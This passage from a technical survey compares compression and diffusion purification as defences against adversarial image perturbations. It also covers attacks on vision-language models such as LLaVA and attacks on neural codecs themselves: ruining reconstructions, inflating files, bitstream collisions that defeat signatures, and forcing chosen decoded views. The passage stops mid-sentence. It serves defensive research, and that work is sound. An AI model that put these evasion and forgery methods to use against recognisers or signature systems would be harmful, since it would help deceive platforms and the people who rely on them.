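Räber and colleagues call CRDR's robustness comparable to that of diffusion, but the table only weakly supports this. They took the diffusion figures from Lee and Kim's paper instead of running those defences in their own set-up, and elsewhere they give Lee and Kim's clean accuracy as 70.7%. A ten-step attack is also a weak test, as the longer attacks on CRDR showed.

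Lee and Kim's own figure may also be too high. They broke Nie and colleagues' purifier with a stronger attack, then tested their improved version only against that same attack. Räber and colleagues point out that an attack designed for the improved version would probably lower its accuracy.

They also ran their own small attack on Lee and Kim's purifier, at 8/255 for 100 steps. To limit the computation, they shortened the purifier to nine diffusion steps and used 64 pictures that the system had labelled correctly. Because the purifier draws new noise each time, the same attacked picture can be labelled correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Accuracy averaged 28.1% over the second half of the attack, or about 20% if pictures mislabelled without an attack are included. Only nine of the 64 pictures kept their correct label at every step. CRDR scored 8.9% with the same perturbation limit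 and number of steps, so diffusion may have a real advantage, but a test with 64 pictures and a shortened purifier is too limited to measure it.

#### Newer adversarially trained models

The two adversarially trained models in the table date from 2019 and 2020, and later ones are much more robust. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists the accuracy of 17 adversarially trained models on 1,000 ImageNet pictures under 100 PGD steps at 4/255. The lowest accuracy is 42.3%, and a wide version of ResNet-50 from 2020 scores 43.7%, with a clean accuracy of 70.5%. ResNet50 behind high-realism CRDR scored 20.8% after 100 steps at the same budget. The pictures and networks differ, but the gap of more than 20 points is too large for those differences alone to explain.

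Many of these models come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defences with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected RobustBench's results for 30 ImageNet models. On average, these models label 73.1% of pictures correctly when the pictures are clean and 46.7% under AutoAttack at 4/255.

The method has improved considerably on small images, but it takes a lot of data. The top entry on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, a 2024 model, has a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255. Its training used 300 million synthetic images in addition to CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, the top entry reaches only 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy.

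Even these figures can fall under an attack designed for the specific model. The second CIFAR-10 entry, which adds an operation called MeanSparse to a trained network, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack. That would have put it first, but BPDA lowered the score to 73.10%.

### What each defence costs

Bunzel compared each robust model's clean accuracy with that of the same architecture after ordinary training. On ImageNet, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by an average of 8.5 percentage points, with results ranging from a loss of 20.5 points to a gain of 0.4. This average may understate the loss, because some comparisons use older published weights even though better ones exist. On CIFAR-100, the average loss was 17.5 points, but many of those comparisons use similar rather than identical architectures.

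CRDR at high realism lowered ResNet50's accuracy by about 19 points, so the defended model does worse than the average adversarially trained ImageNet model on both clean and attacked pictures. Milder compression, like the hyperprior codec's, would preserve more clean accuracy but give almost no protection from an informed attacker.

Compression's clearest advantage is that it is much faster than diffusion. Räber and colleagues report that Lee and Kim's diffusion purifier takes over 60 minutes to process 100 pictures on an RTX 3090 graphics card, while CRDR takes 1.5 seconds. ResNet50 takes 0.5 seconds to classify them. Classification therefore takes four times as long with CRDR and more than 7,200 times as long with the diffusion purifier.

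Some diffusion purifiers are faster. Fu and colleagues measured 2.3 seconds per picture for DiffPure, compared with 0.01 seconds for a JPEG-based defence. DiffPure also needed 2.7 gigabytes of graphics memory, whereas the JPEG defence ran on an ordinary processor. An adversarially trained recogniser adds no time.

Diffusion takes so much computation that it is also hard to test. The 64-picture attack took two days on two A100 graphics cards, or an hour and a half per picture on each card. Räber and colleagues spent about 2,000 more hours of computing on an attack that used a U-Net as a stand-in for the purifier, but it failed. At 8/255, the system labelled 69% of the attacked pictures correctly, compared with 68% of the clean ones. They suspect that the U-Net could not imitate a purifier whose output varies so much from run to run. The computation required is an obstacle for attackers with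 little hardware, but it is not evidence that the defence would survive an attacker with enough of it.

Codecs and purifiers both work without retraining the recogniser, which matters to an operator who has no access to its weights or uses many recognisers. Some handle a wider range of pictures than others. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) warn in *Fighting Fire with Fire (F3)* that a diffusion model trained on natural scenes can distort faces, charts or documents. Such a model also usually expects pictures of a fixed size. A neural codec trained on photographs could similarly distort unfamiliar material. JPEG accepts any picture, but it was one of the weakest defences against an informed attacker.

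### Adding a codec to a robust classifier

Adding compression to adversarial training can reduce accuracy, even though compression might remove part of a perturbation and adversarial training might help the classifier tolerate the rest. Räber and colleagues found that the 11 robust classifiers, all leading RobustBench models, did worse behind CRDR at every budget they tried. The table shows the accuracy of four of them, in per cent, without and with CRDR.

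| Model | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh ConvNeXt-B | 75.9 → 73.5 | 58.0 → 52.2 | 38.8 → 32.6 | 16.2 → 12.1 |
| Liu Swin-L | 79.0 → 77.1 | 61.9 → 57.0 | 43.0 → 36.8 | 22.2 → 16.0 |
| Amini Swin-L | 79.0 → 77.1 | 65.1 → 60.2 | 49.4 → 41.7 | 25.1 → 17.3 |
| Bai MixedNUTS | 81.5 → 80.1 | 70.7 → 66.8 | 51.1 → 46.0 | 14.3 → 11.6 |

Compression may remove features that these classifiers rely on. Räber and colleagues also suggest that the classifiers may be overfitted to clean ImageNet photographs and photographs with exactly the noise that PGD produces, while the codec's output is neither. They leave open which explanation is right.

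Lost information is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Across the 11 models, the average loss with CRDR was 2.2 points on clean pictures but 5.1 points at 4/255. If CRDR only removed useful detail, the two losses would likely be closer.

A third possibility is that the codec enlarges the perturbation. Adversarial training prepares a classifier for changes of up to ε at its own input. With a codec in front, ε limits the change at the codec's input instead, and the decoded clean and attacked images can differ by more than ε. Räber and colleagues multiplied the attacker's noise by ten to make it visible in an illustration, but multiplied the resulting difference in the reconstruction by only three, which suggests that the difference had grown. They did not test whether this caused the loss.

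Adversarially training the recogniser on the codec's output, with attacks computed through the codec, would address both the unfamiliar pictures and the enlarged perturbations. But it would require retraining the recogniser, and the main attraction of a codec is that it avoids this.

### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes a picture and a text prompt and responds in text, such as a caption or an answer to a question. A vision encoder, often from a model called CLIP, turns the picture into lists of numbers called embeddings, and a language model processes them together with the prompt. CLIP can also classify a picture on its own by comparing the picture's embedding with those of written labels.

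Since retraining such a large model takes a lot of compute, researchers usually apply adversarial training only to the vision encoder. TeCoA trains it on labelled ImageNet pictures. FARE trains it without labels to keep the embedding of an attacked picture close to that of the clean one.

Fu and colleagues compared both with DiffPure and with JPEG-DL, a trainable JPEG layer that Salamah and colleagues published in 2025. They also tested their own method, DiffCAP, which gradually adds noise until the picture's embedding nearly stops changing, then removes the noise with a diffusion model. The table shows captioning results for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA 1.5 on 500 pictures from COCO. It also shows CLIP's accuracy on 1,000 pictures from ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions. The caption score, CIDEr, measures agreement with human-written captions and can exceed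 100.

| Defence | Captions, clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 16/255 | Labels, clean (%) | 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 1.5 | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 88.3 | 50.9 | 35.3 | – | 74.3 | 41.9 |
| FARE | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 | – | 80.2 | 40.6 |
| JPEG-DL | 113.3 | 106.4 | 77.2 | 5.0 | 87.8 | 16.4 |
| DiffPure | 106.5 | 108.4 | 105.0 | 100.0 | 81.0 | 79.7 |
| DiffCAP | 120.4 | 119.6 | 116.9 | 109.7 | 87.2 | 81.1 |

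JPEG-DL barely reduced performance on clean images. It beat the robust encoders at captioning but did worse at labelling. Its protection disappeared as the perturbation budget grew, perhaps because the perturbation became too large for the rounding to remove. The diffusion methods weakened very little, even at a budget of 16/255.

Compression did better than DiffPure where the task depended on fine detail. On TextVQA, which asks about writing in pictures, LLaVA answered 37.1% of questions correctly without an attack or a defence. On clean pictures, it scored 34.6% with JPEG-DL and 20.9% with DiffPure. Under an attack of strength 2/255, it scored 27.2% with JPEG-DL and 22.0% with DiffPure. At 4/255, the two defences were about level, at 21.1% and 22.2%. DiffPure seems to blur or redraw letters, much as some realistic codecs do.

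These comparisons favour purification, because the attacker had the model's gradients but did not know about the defence. The attacker could therefore account for a robust encoder, which is part of the model, but not for JPEG-DL or the diffusion methods, which are outside it. On ImageNet, even plain JPEG did well against an attacker who was unaware of it.

Fu and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on DiffCAP but reported none on JPEG-DL. Under attack at 8/255, DiffCAP kept LLaVA's COCO caption score at 114.9, compared with 122.2 on clean pictures. The attack used 100 pictures, 50 steps, the identity function as a stand-in for the purifier, and an average over three random draws. But the identity function can be a poor stand-in for a defence that redraws the picture, as it was for high-realism CRDR, so an attack that uses gradients through the diffusion process might do much more damage to DiffCAP.

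Zhang and colleagues tested JPEG under an adaptive attack, a version of AutoAttack designed for randomised defences. The attack ran for 20 steps with a perturbation limit of 8/255, and it targeted two sizes of LLaVA 1.5 that answered questions about photographs. The table gives scores out of 100.

| Defence | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None, no attack | 76.2 | 77.4 |
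| Super-resolution | 26.6 | 27.8 |
| JPEG | 33.0 | 37.8 |
| Random resizing and padding | 43.1 | 41.5 |
| F3 | 60.2 | 62.6 |

F3, Zhang and colleagues' own method, adds noise to the attacked picture to steer the language model's attention towards the pattern it has on a randomly disturbed copy. With JPEG, both models lost more than half of their clean score. Random resizing did better, though it discards much less detail. JPEG's true score may be even lower, because this version of AutoAttack averages over random draws, which does not get around JPEG's rounding.

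Zhang and colleagues compared F3 with DiffPure only under an attack that was not designed to overcome the defence. On InstructBLIP, another 7-billion-parameter model, DiffPure raised the score from 28.9 to 61.6 and F3 raised it to 52.5. The model took about 50 times as long to run with DiffPure and about four times as long with F3.

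## How can compression make an attack on a recogniser stronger?

Rounding during compression can erase some perturbations and enlarge others. With a quantisation step of 16, a DCT coefficient of 39.9 decodes to 32 and one of 40.1 decodes to 48, so a change of 0.2 becomes a change of 16. Compression can also help an attacker less directly, by producing artefacts that confuse the recogniser or by adding false detail that changes what an object appears to be.

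### When rounding enlarges a change

Raising one pixel by one brightness level shifts a DCT coefficient by up to 0.24. If that shift carries the coefficient past 40, its decoded value rises by 16, which adds a wave pattern across all 64 pixels of the block. The pixels change by about 2 levels on average and by nearly 4 at most.

How often this happens depends on where the coefficients lie. Suppose they are spread evenly over rounding intervals of width 16, and a perturbation shifts each one by 4. Three quarters stay in the same interval and lose the perturbation, while the other quarter jump by 16. The average change is still 4, but the average squared change rises from 16 to 64. In a real photograph, fewer coefficients jump because most start near zero, but an attacker who knows the quantisation table can target the ones near an edge.

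In a neural codec, a latent value that rises from 2.4 to 2.6 rounds to 3 instead of 2. The decoder applies its filters to the changed value and its neighbours, and each layer spreads the change further. In a decoder with four layers that each double the resolution using 5×5 filters, one latent value can affect an area of 61×61 pixels. The trained weights determine how strong the effect is. If the codec predicts later values from earlier ones and rounds only the prediction error, the jump from 2 to 3 can also change how later values round.

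Engineers round a neural network's internal values to save computation. In *Defensive Quantization*, Lin, Gan and Han (2019) measured how this rounding affects an attack on a classifier. They attacked 128 CIFAR-10 pictures and compared the first layer's output for the clean and attacked versions. Rounding that output to 3 bits reduced the difference when the attack's budget was small, but increased it when the budget exceeded 3/255.

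Later layers of a network tend to magnify a perturbation, so it may be large by the time the network rounds it. Rounding to 4 bits throughout the network lowered its accuracy on clean pictures only from 94.8% to 93.9%, but lowered its accuracy under FGSM at 8/255 from 39.3% to 19.0%. Lin and colleagues then trained networks whose layers magnified changes less. In the most strongly constrained one, 5-bit rounding raised accuracy under attack from 49.1% to 51.8%. A codec's analysis transform could similarly magnify a perturbation before rounding, although these experiments did not involve a codec.

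Sui and colleagues tested a neural codec and found perturbations that reduce a classifier's accuracy mainly after compression. They designed each attack for a ResNet-20 classifier that received the codec's output, and also gave the attacked pictures directly to the classifier without compression. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the codec's highest quality level.

| Perturbation budget | Attacked picture, uncompressed | Attacked picture, compressed |
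|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 89.4 | 50.5 |
| 4/255 | 78.0 | 32.5 |
| 16/255 | 46.4 | 5.5 |

The codec's ordinary loss of detail can't explain this gap, because accuracy at the highest quality level was 87.2% under perturbations made for the lowest level. A platform that checks uploads before compressing them could therefore approve a picture that its codec then makes harmful. But Sui and colleagues did not report an attack designed for the classifier alone, so their results don't show that removing the codec would make the system safer.

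### Altering the picture after compression

Evans and colleagues compress and decode each picture before adding the perturbation, so rounding can neither remove nor enlarge it. The attacker changes ordinary pixel values rather than DCT coefficients or the bitstream, although they describe this as an attack in a "compressed representation".

The experiments used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with ResNet and ViT classifiers of several sizes. The codecs were JPEG, PCA and PatchSVD. The last two rebuild pictures from a limited number of statistical patterns, and none of the three is a neural codec. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet in per cent.

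| Classifier | Clean | JPEG only | FGSM | JPEG, then FGSM | PGD | JPEG, then PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 67.3 | 54.7 | 15.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 80.1 | 66.3 | 52.5 | 32.6 | 9.7 | 1.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.0 | 70.7 | 46.8 | 33.5 | 5.1 | 0.6 |
| ViT-L/16 | 78.8 | 68.7 | 48.2 | 33.6 | 6.3 | 0.6 |

With ResNet-50, PGD caused errors on 90.3% of the original pictures and 99.0% of the compressed ones. PCA gave almost the same result as JPEG.

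Results are less consistent on the smaller datasets. On CIFAR-10, PGD reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to zero with or without compression. On CIFAR-100, compression made PGD weaker against the ResNets. ResNet-18's accuracy was 0.01% under ordinary PGD and 4.73% when JPEG came first, while ResNet-50's was 0.12% and 8.91%. Compression made PGD stronger against ViT-L/16, whose accuracy was 14.47% under ordinary PGD and 3.67% when JPEG came first.

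Evans and colleagues also tried compressing CIFAR-100 pictures after the attack instead of before it. FGSM alone reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 23.4%, and accuracy was 8.5% when compression came first. Compressing the attacked pictures raised accuracy to 45.9%, a partial recovery that agrees with the older research on JPEG as a defence.

### Were the attacks equally strong?

Evans and colleagues write that they used identical perturbation budgets, but their list of default settings gives different ones:

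| Attack | Budget, in brightness levels out of 255 | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2.6 | 1 |
| JPEG, then FGSM | 5.1 | 1 |
| PGD | 2 | 5 |
| JPEG, then PGD | 5.1 | 10 |

If these defaults apply to the ImageNet results, the attacks after compression had at least twice the budget, and PGD also had twice as many steps. Either advantage could explain much of the difference.

The reported distortions are inconclusive. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, PGD gave a PSNR of 38.3 dB and JPEG followed by PGD gave 30.6 dB, so the combined attack produced almost six times the squared error. But the PSNR for FGSM is 14.3 dB, equivalent to a typical change of 49 brightness levels, which is far more than the listed budget allows. On CIFAR-10, the imbalance may be reversed. Ordinary FGSM is listed with a budget of 15 levels, and the PSNR for JPEG followed by FGSM suggests a smaller budget, yet the combined attack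 did more damage.

Even with the same ε, the two attacks would not change the original photograph equally. An attack after compression produces C(x) + η, which differs from the original by

(C(x) − x) + η

The budget limits η but not C(x) − x, the codec's own error. The comparison is fair for measuring how much an attacker must add when the platform compresses every picture, but not for judging which of two equally distorted pictures is more likely to fool a recogniser.

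One experiment does claim to vary the budget equally for both attacks. The table shows accuracy in per cent for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100.

| ε | FGSM | JPEG, then FGSM | PGD | JPEG, then PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 42.1 | 38.2 | 28.5 | 22.1 |
| 0.04 | 22.8 | 19.5 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.06 | 10.0 | 8.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 0 | 0 |

The advantage is now only a few points, and JPEG's ordinary effect on accuracy could explain it. For FGSM, the gap shrinks from 3.9 points to 0.7 as the budget grows, although Evans and colleagues write that it widens. The table also conflicts with their main results. It gives FGSM accuracies of 10.0% and 8.5% for a budget of 0.06, but the main results give the same figures for a budget of 0.03.

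Adversarially trained classifiers provide somewhat better evidence, because their accuracy under ordinary PGD is not close to zero and a further loss can be measured. Evans and colleagues tested six on CIFAR-100 at 8/255. Accuracy under PGD was 4.5 to 8.2 percentage points lower when JPEG came first. But they do not report the classifiers' accuracy on compressed pictures without an attack, so the share of the loss due to JPEG alone is unknown.

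### Does compression bring the wrong labels closer?

Evans and colleagues explain their results by what they call decision space reduction. A classifier gives each possible label a score, and its margin is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other:

m(x) = f_y(x) − max f_k(x), over all labels k ≠ y

The classifier is right when the margin is positive. Compression discards some of the evidence for the correct label, so the margin may shrink, and a smaller perturbation may then be enough to make it negative.

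To test this, they took 100 correctly labelled pictures and sampled a 61×61 grid of altered versions around each one. One axis followed the gradient of the loss, and the other a random direction at right angles to it. They then compressed every version at JPEG qualities from 95 down to 10. As quality fell, the classifier labelled fewer of the versions correctly and the average margin shrank.

These measurements show that strong compression makes correct answers less secure, but they don't test the attack directly. Evans and colleagues altered the picture before compressing it, so they measured f(C(x + δ)), whereas their attacker alters the picture after compression, which gives f(C(x) + η). A direct test would alter pictures that had already been compressed, without compressing them again.

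Their mathematical argument has a similar gap. They state that the robust radius, the size of the smallest change that alters the label, satisfies

r(x) ≤ m(C(x)) / (L_f · L_C)

where L_f and L_C are the largest factors by which the classifier and the codec can magnify a change. But their proof shows that any change smaller than the right-hand side cannot alter the label, which makes it a lower bound on the radius. A smaller margin therefore weakens the guarantee of safety without proving that a successful attack lies closer. The proof also needs L_C to be finite, and rounding has no such limit. Going from 39.9 to 40.1 magnifies the change 80 times, and going from 39.99 to 40.01 magnifies it 800 times.

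The explanation is still plausible. Compression lowers accuracy on unattacked pictures, so it must turn some margins negative, and it probably narrows many others. The experiments don't yet show how much this helps an attacker with a fixed budget.

### Artefacts that resemble something else

Compression artefacts can make a picture unlike any that the recogniser was trained on. Räber and colleagues suggest that a large enough artefact can itself act as an adversarial perturbation. They found that the distortion level that gave the best protection rose as the codec became more realistic. They think this is because a more realistic codec leaves fewer artefacts, so it can compress more strongly before the artefacts do harm.

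The clearest measured case with JPEG AI concerns deepfake detectors, which classify pictures as genuine or computer-generated. In *Is JPEG AI going to change image forensics?*, Cannas, Mandelli and colleagues (2024) compressed nine detectors' own test pictures and ran the detectors on them. The table shows the median percentage of genuine pictures that the detectors classified as fake.

| Bits per pixel | Genuine pictures called fake (%) |
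|---|---|
| Not compressed with JPEG AI | 4 |
| 0.12 | 72 |
| 0.25 | 65 |
| 0.5 | 38 |
| 0.75 | 22 |
| 1.0 | 8 |

Individual detectors varied widely. At 0.12 bits per pixel, one detector's false alarm rate rose from 3% to 96%, while another's rose only from 1% to 16%. A third detector classified 97% of genuine pictures as fake even at 1 bit per pixel. Four of the nine detectors did no better than chance at the lowest rate.

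Cannas and colleagues traced the likely cause to how decoders enlarge a small latent into a full picture. Image generators do something similar, and both leave regular peaks in a picture's frequency spectrum. The peaks from JPEG AI are weaker, but the detectors apparently still treat them as signs of a fake. Ordinary JPEG had roughly the opposite effect on the detectors' errors. Preliminary tests suggested that training detectors on JPEG AI pictures too could reduce the problem.

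These errors are accidental, but someone who wanted to discredit a genuine photograph could exploit them by saving the photograph with JPEG AI at a low bitrate. They would not need to calculate a perturbation or know how the detector works.

Results from face recognition show that JPEG AI does not harm recognisers in general. In *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression*, Hurtik and Sochor (2026) compressed face pictures to at most 1,024 bytes. At 112×112 pixels, JPEG AI gave an equal error rate of 0.09%, measured at the threshold where a system wrongly accepts strangers as often as it wrongly rejects the right person. At 224×224 pixels, where 1,024 bytes is 0.16 bits per pixel, JPEG AI preserved identity better than any other codec they tested. *Optimizing Image Preparation and Compression for Face Recognition within 1024 Bytes* (2026) also found JPEG AI suitable, and found that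 reducing the resolution and blurring faces before compression improved recognition.

The harm therefore depends on what the recogniser uses in the picture as well as on the bitrate. A deepfake detector detects faint traces of how a picture was made, and the codec can leave similar traces, whereas a face recogniser uses features that JPEG AI largely preserves.

Combining codecs can be riskier than using one. Hurtik and Sochor found that compressing faces repeatedly with the same codec did little harm, but converting JPEG XL files to HEIF, a format based on HEVC, raised the equal error rate by 16 to 21 percentage points. A photograph that passes through several platforms could be compressed with such a combination without anyone choosing it.

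### When the decoder invents a different object

A generative codec can change what a picture shows without the visible damage that artefacts usually cause. Hofer and Böhme divide such errors into changes of amplitude, geometry and shape. In their examples, a watch showing the time appears switched off, and a leaf looks like a crack in the floor. They treat changes to symbols as especially serious, because a slight change to a digit, a traffic sign or a religious emblem can alter its meaning completely.

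A recogniser cannot correct this kind of error from the picture alone. Google's text recognition software, for example, read HiFiC's altered digits as easily as people did.

Such errors mostly affect small details, but they spread to whole objects when too few bits remain. *Rethinking Generative Image Compression at Extremely Low Bitrates* (2026) tested generative codecs at lower bitrates than their designers had. Objects deformed or disappeared, and the meaning of scenes changed abruptly. The paper calls this semantic collapse and argues that it is avoidable in principle. Even with no bits, a decoder could generate a natural-looking picture, though it would be unrelated to the original.

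An attacker might use a small perturbation to choose which false object the decoder generates, but the evidence so far is more limited. Räber and colleagues used white-box attacks to alter the texture that high-realism CRDR generates, but they did not try to turn one object into another that people would also recognise.

### Enlarging the error without targeting the recogniser

Räber and colleagues tested whether magnification by the codec is harmful enough on its own for an attacker to ignore the recogniser. They ran 20 attack steps to maximise the mean squared error between the input and the codec's output. The table compares ResNet50's accuracy on ImageNet, in per cent, under this "error attack" and under ordinary PGD, which targets the classifier but ignores the codec.

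| Codec | No attack | Error attack, 4/255 | Ordinary PGD, 4/255 | Error attack, 16/255 | Ordinary PGD, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.3 | 68.7 | 65.7 | 53.0 | 49.5 |
| HiFiC | 61.5 | 59.2 | 59.5 | 45.2 | 51.7 |
| ELIC | 60.0 | 54.5 | 58.8 | 36.5 | 54.7 |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0 | 41.3 | 44.9 | 27.8 | 41.4 |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7 | 55.7 | 59.8 | 36.7 | 52.7 |

At 4/255, the error attack lowered accuracy by 6 points with high-realism CRDR and by less than 2 with JPEG. An attack that used gradients through both CRDR and the classifier lowered it by 27 points. A large reconstruction error therefore does limited harm unless it also pushes the classifier towards a wrong label. ViT showed the same pattern, losing 5 points with high-realism CRDR and 1 point with JPEG.

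The neural codecs appear to magnify perturbations that target them. The error attack used no information about the classifier, yet it did more damage than ordinary PGD with all four neural settings in the table. Ordinary PGD did more damage than the error attack only with JPEG. The comparison is slightly uneven because ordinary PGD ran for only ten steps. The result for JPEG may also be too favourable, because JPEG's rounding gives the error attack poor gradients.

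### What decides between protection and amplification

A codec can remove a perturbation only if the attacker adds it before compression. If the attacker doesn't know about the codec, rounding is then likely to weaken the perturbation. Hurtik and Sochor found this for faces too, when the attacker had no access to the face recogniser, but the codecs that removed most of the perturbation preserved identity worst. If the attacker alters the picture after the last compression, the codec gives no protection, and any accuracy the recogniser has already lost to compression makes the attack easier.

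When the perturbation does pass through the codec, its effect depends less on its size in pixels than on its size relative to the distance from the nearest rounding boundary. Coarse quantisation steps protect against changes that stay within a rounding interval but magnify changes that cross a boundary. An informed attacker can look for changes that cross a boundary and also push the recogniser towards a wrong label.

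The recogniser's own robustness then determines whether the codec helps or harms it. An ordinary classifier has almost no accuracy left under PGD, so even a codec that magnifies some changes can improve the result. The adversarially trained classifiers that Räber and colleagues placed behind CRDR kept much more of their accuracy under attack, and every one of them did worse with the codec.

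## Can the codec itself be attacked?

The error attack by Räber and colleagues used the codec to lower a classifier's accuracy. Other attackers may instead want to spoil the pictures a service stores, fill up its disks, forge a signed photograph or change what the recipient sees. In each attack below, the attacker alters only the input picture, not the codec's weights.

These attackers usually have full access to the codec. An operator can keep a recogniser secret, but a codec is only useful if other people's devices can decode its files. In *Towards Robust Neural Image Compression*, Chen and Ma (2021) assume a white-box attacker because compression standards are public.

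### Ruining the reconstruction

Chen and Ma look for an altered picture x' that resembles the original x but decodes to something very different:

maximise D(C(x), C(x')), subject to D(x, x') < ε

D is a distance between pictures, such as mean squared error, so ε here limits the average change instead of the largest change to any pixel. Chen and Ma attacked eight neural codecs, including the factorised and hyperprior codecs of Ballé and colleagues, the serial-context codec of Minnen and colleagues, and HiFiC. All eight were vulnerable, regardless of network design, training loss or quality setting. PGD and two similar attacks did almost equally well. Chen and Ma also designed their own attack, FTDA, to match the strength of Carlini and Wagner's attack with less computation.

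A neural codec can also fail without an attacker. When Chen and Ma compressed a picture 50 times in a row with the hyperprior codec, the picture developed visible damage that JPEG did not cause.

### Why JPEG is harder to break

Write e for the codec's error on the original picture and e' for its error on the altered one. The two decoded pictures then differ by

C(x') − C(x) = δ + e' − e

The perturbation δ is small, and so is e if the codec works well on ordinary photographs. Serious damage therefore requires a large e'. In JPEG's brightness channel, the quantisation table limits e' for every picture. A coefficient with a step of 16 is always decoded to within 8 of its true value, and the inverse DCT preserves the overall size of these errors. An attacker can push coefficients towards the edges of their rounding intervals but cannot make the error exceed this limit.

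A neural codec has no such guarantee. Its decoder has learned to undo the encoder on photographs, and it may do so badly on other inputs. Chen and Ma point out that each layer can magnify certain patterns. A typical codec has four main layers in the encoder and four in the decoder, so a pattern that grew by half in every layer would end up about 26 times as large. Even if the transform is exactly invertible, the decoder can magnify the rounding error.

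The DCT preserves distances between pictures, while a neural encoder stretches some differences and shrinks others. A tiny change to the picture can therefore alter the latent a lot, which may ruin the reconstruction or inflate the file. Two clearly different pictures can also have almost the same latent.

### Inflating the file

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *MALICE*, try to make the compressed file as large as possible:

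maximise R(ŷ') + R(ẑ'), subject to ‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε

The two terms are the entropy model's estimates of the bits needed for the latent and for the side information. An attacker could use such pictures to fill a device's storage or saturate its network connection. Liu and colleagues altered the 24 Kodak photographs by an average of 7/255 per pixel and tested six codecs at six quality settings. The table shows the factor by which the files grew at three of the settings.

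| Codec | Quality 1 (lowest) | Quality 3 | Quality 6 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factorised prior | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Scale hyperprior | 4.5 | 5.6 | 6.6 |
| Hyperprior for mean and scale | 4.7 | 7.0 | 21.0 |
| Hyperprior with serial context | 56.3 | 24.1 | 17.1 |
| Cheng and colleagues (2020) | 6.0 | 9.9 | 19.8 |
| The same codec with attention | 2.8 | 3.6 | 8.6 |

The serial-context codec normally produces smaller files than the factorised one, which raises its ratio. But based on the BD-rates that Lu and colleagues list, this explains only a factor of about 1.5, far less than the gap between 1.6 and 56.3.

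The entropy model's sharper predictions are a more likely cause. In a patch of clear sky where a hyperprior lets a 0 take almost no bits, a 2 can take about 30. An attacker gains most by producing values to which the model assigns almost no probability. With serial context, each such value also distorts the predictions for up to 12 later ones. A factorised prior can't adapt to the sky, so it assigns some probability to large values even there.

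At the lowest quality setting, the attack changed the PSNR by no more than 2%, so the larger file might be the only sign of the attack. At the highest setting, the PSNR fell by 11% to 43%.

Liu and colleagues also tested an attacker who had no access to the codec's internals. This attacker designed the perturbations on a substitute, a small network that imitates JPEG's transform and quantisation and adds a learned entropy model. These perturbations increased file sizes by a factor of 1.9 at most.

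#### Harming rate and quality together

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Learning-based Image Compression Against Rate-Distortion Attacks* (2024) attacks file size and picture quality together in eight codecs. It presents one attack for a specific compression ratio and another for when the attacker doesn't know the ratio. The second case is realistic because the platform usually chooses the ratio.

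Attacks on quality also tend to increase the file size. In *Exploring adversarial robustness of JPEG AI*, Kovalev, Bychkov and colleagues (2024) found that files grew even when the attack targeted only the reconstruction, which they attribute to the noisier structure of the altered pictures. If a service enforced a fixed file size, the codec would have to quantise more coarsely, so the attack would lower the quality instead.

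### One bitstream for two pictures

Every lossy codec encodes some different pictures to the same bitstream. With JPEG, two such pictures can differ by at most one quantisation step in each coefficient, so they normally look alike. In *Bitstream Collisions in Neural Image Compression via Adversarial Perturbations*, Madden, Dorje and Li (2025) found pictures that look completely different but that a neural codec encodes to the same bitstream.

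The attacker starts with a source picture and changes it until its latent matches that of a chosen target:

minimise ‖f(x) − f(x_target)‖, starting from x = x_source

Here f is the analysis transform. The attack leaves out rounding and entropy coding, because latents that are close enough round to the same numbers. Ordinary gradient descent either fails to get close enough or turns the source into the target. Madden and colleagues solved this by changing only every third row of pixels, so most of the source picture stays intact. They set no perturbation budget and stopped as soon as the bitstreams matched.

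The tests covered two factorised codecs and the scale hyperprior, using faces, ImageNet pictures and Kodak photographs, all resized to 256×256 pixels. Against the factorised codecs, the attack always succeeded at the three lowest quality settings. At the fourth, it succeeded on 32% of the faces and more than 90% of the other pictures, and at higher settings it always failed. The hyperprior codec was more resistant, with success rates of 5% to 33% at the lowest setting and zero from the third setting upwards. The attack never succeeded against JPEG.

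The altered pictures are visibly noisy. Their average MS-SSIM was about 0.73 compared with the source and 0.14 with the target. A person would probably still recognise the source but might notice that something was wrong. PGD, which Madden and colleagues limited to about 25/255, produced no collisions.

A collision can defeat a digital signature. If a system compresses a photograph and signs the bitstream, an attacker can substitute the colliding picture and the signature will still match. The photographer could also deny having signed the original. A recogniser that receives the decoded picture gets the same input in both cases, so even a perfectly robust one has to give both pictures the same label.

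Madden and colleagues explain the difference between codecs with an upper limit on how far apart two colliding pictures can be. For random pictures with independent pixels of variance 1, the limit is √2 per pixel for an orthogonal transform such as the DCT. For a neural encoder, the limit is √2 · C, where

C = max ‖x − y‖ / ‖f(x) − f(y)‖

and the maximum is over all pairs of pictures x and y. The value √2 is itself the typical distance between two unrelated pictures of this kind, so on its own it rules out very little. The useful quantity is C, which measures how strongly the encoder can shrink a difference. An encoder that stretches small differences makes collisions harder, but it gives an attacker more opportunity to ruin the picture or inflate the file.

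### Choosing what the recipient sees

An attacker may also want the decoder to show a particular false picture without adding visible noise to the input. Chen and Ma had managed this for part of a photograph and for whole images of 28×28 pixels. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Control Your View*, did it for whole photographs of 768×512 pixels:

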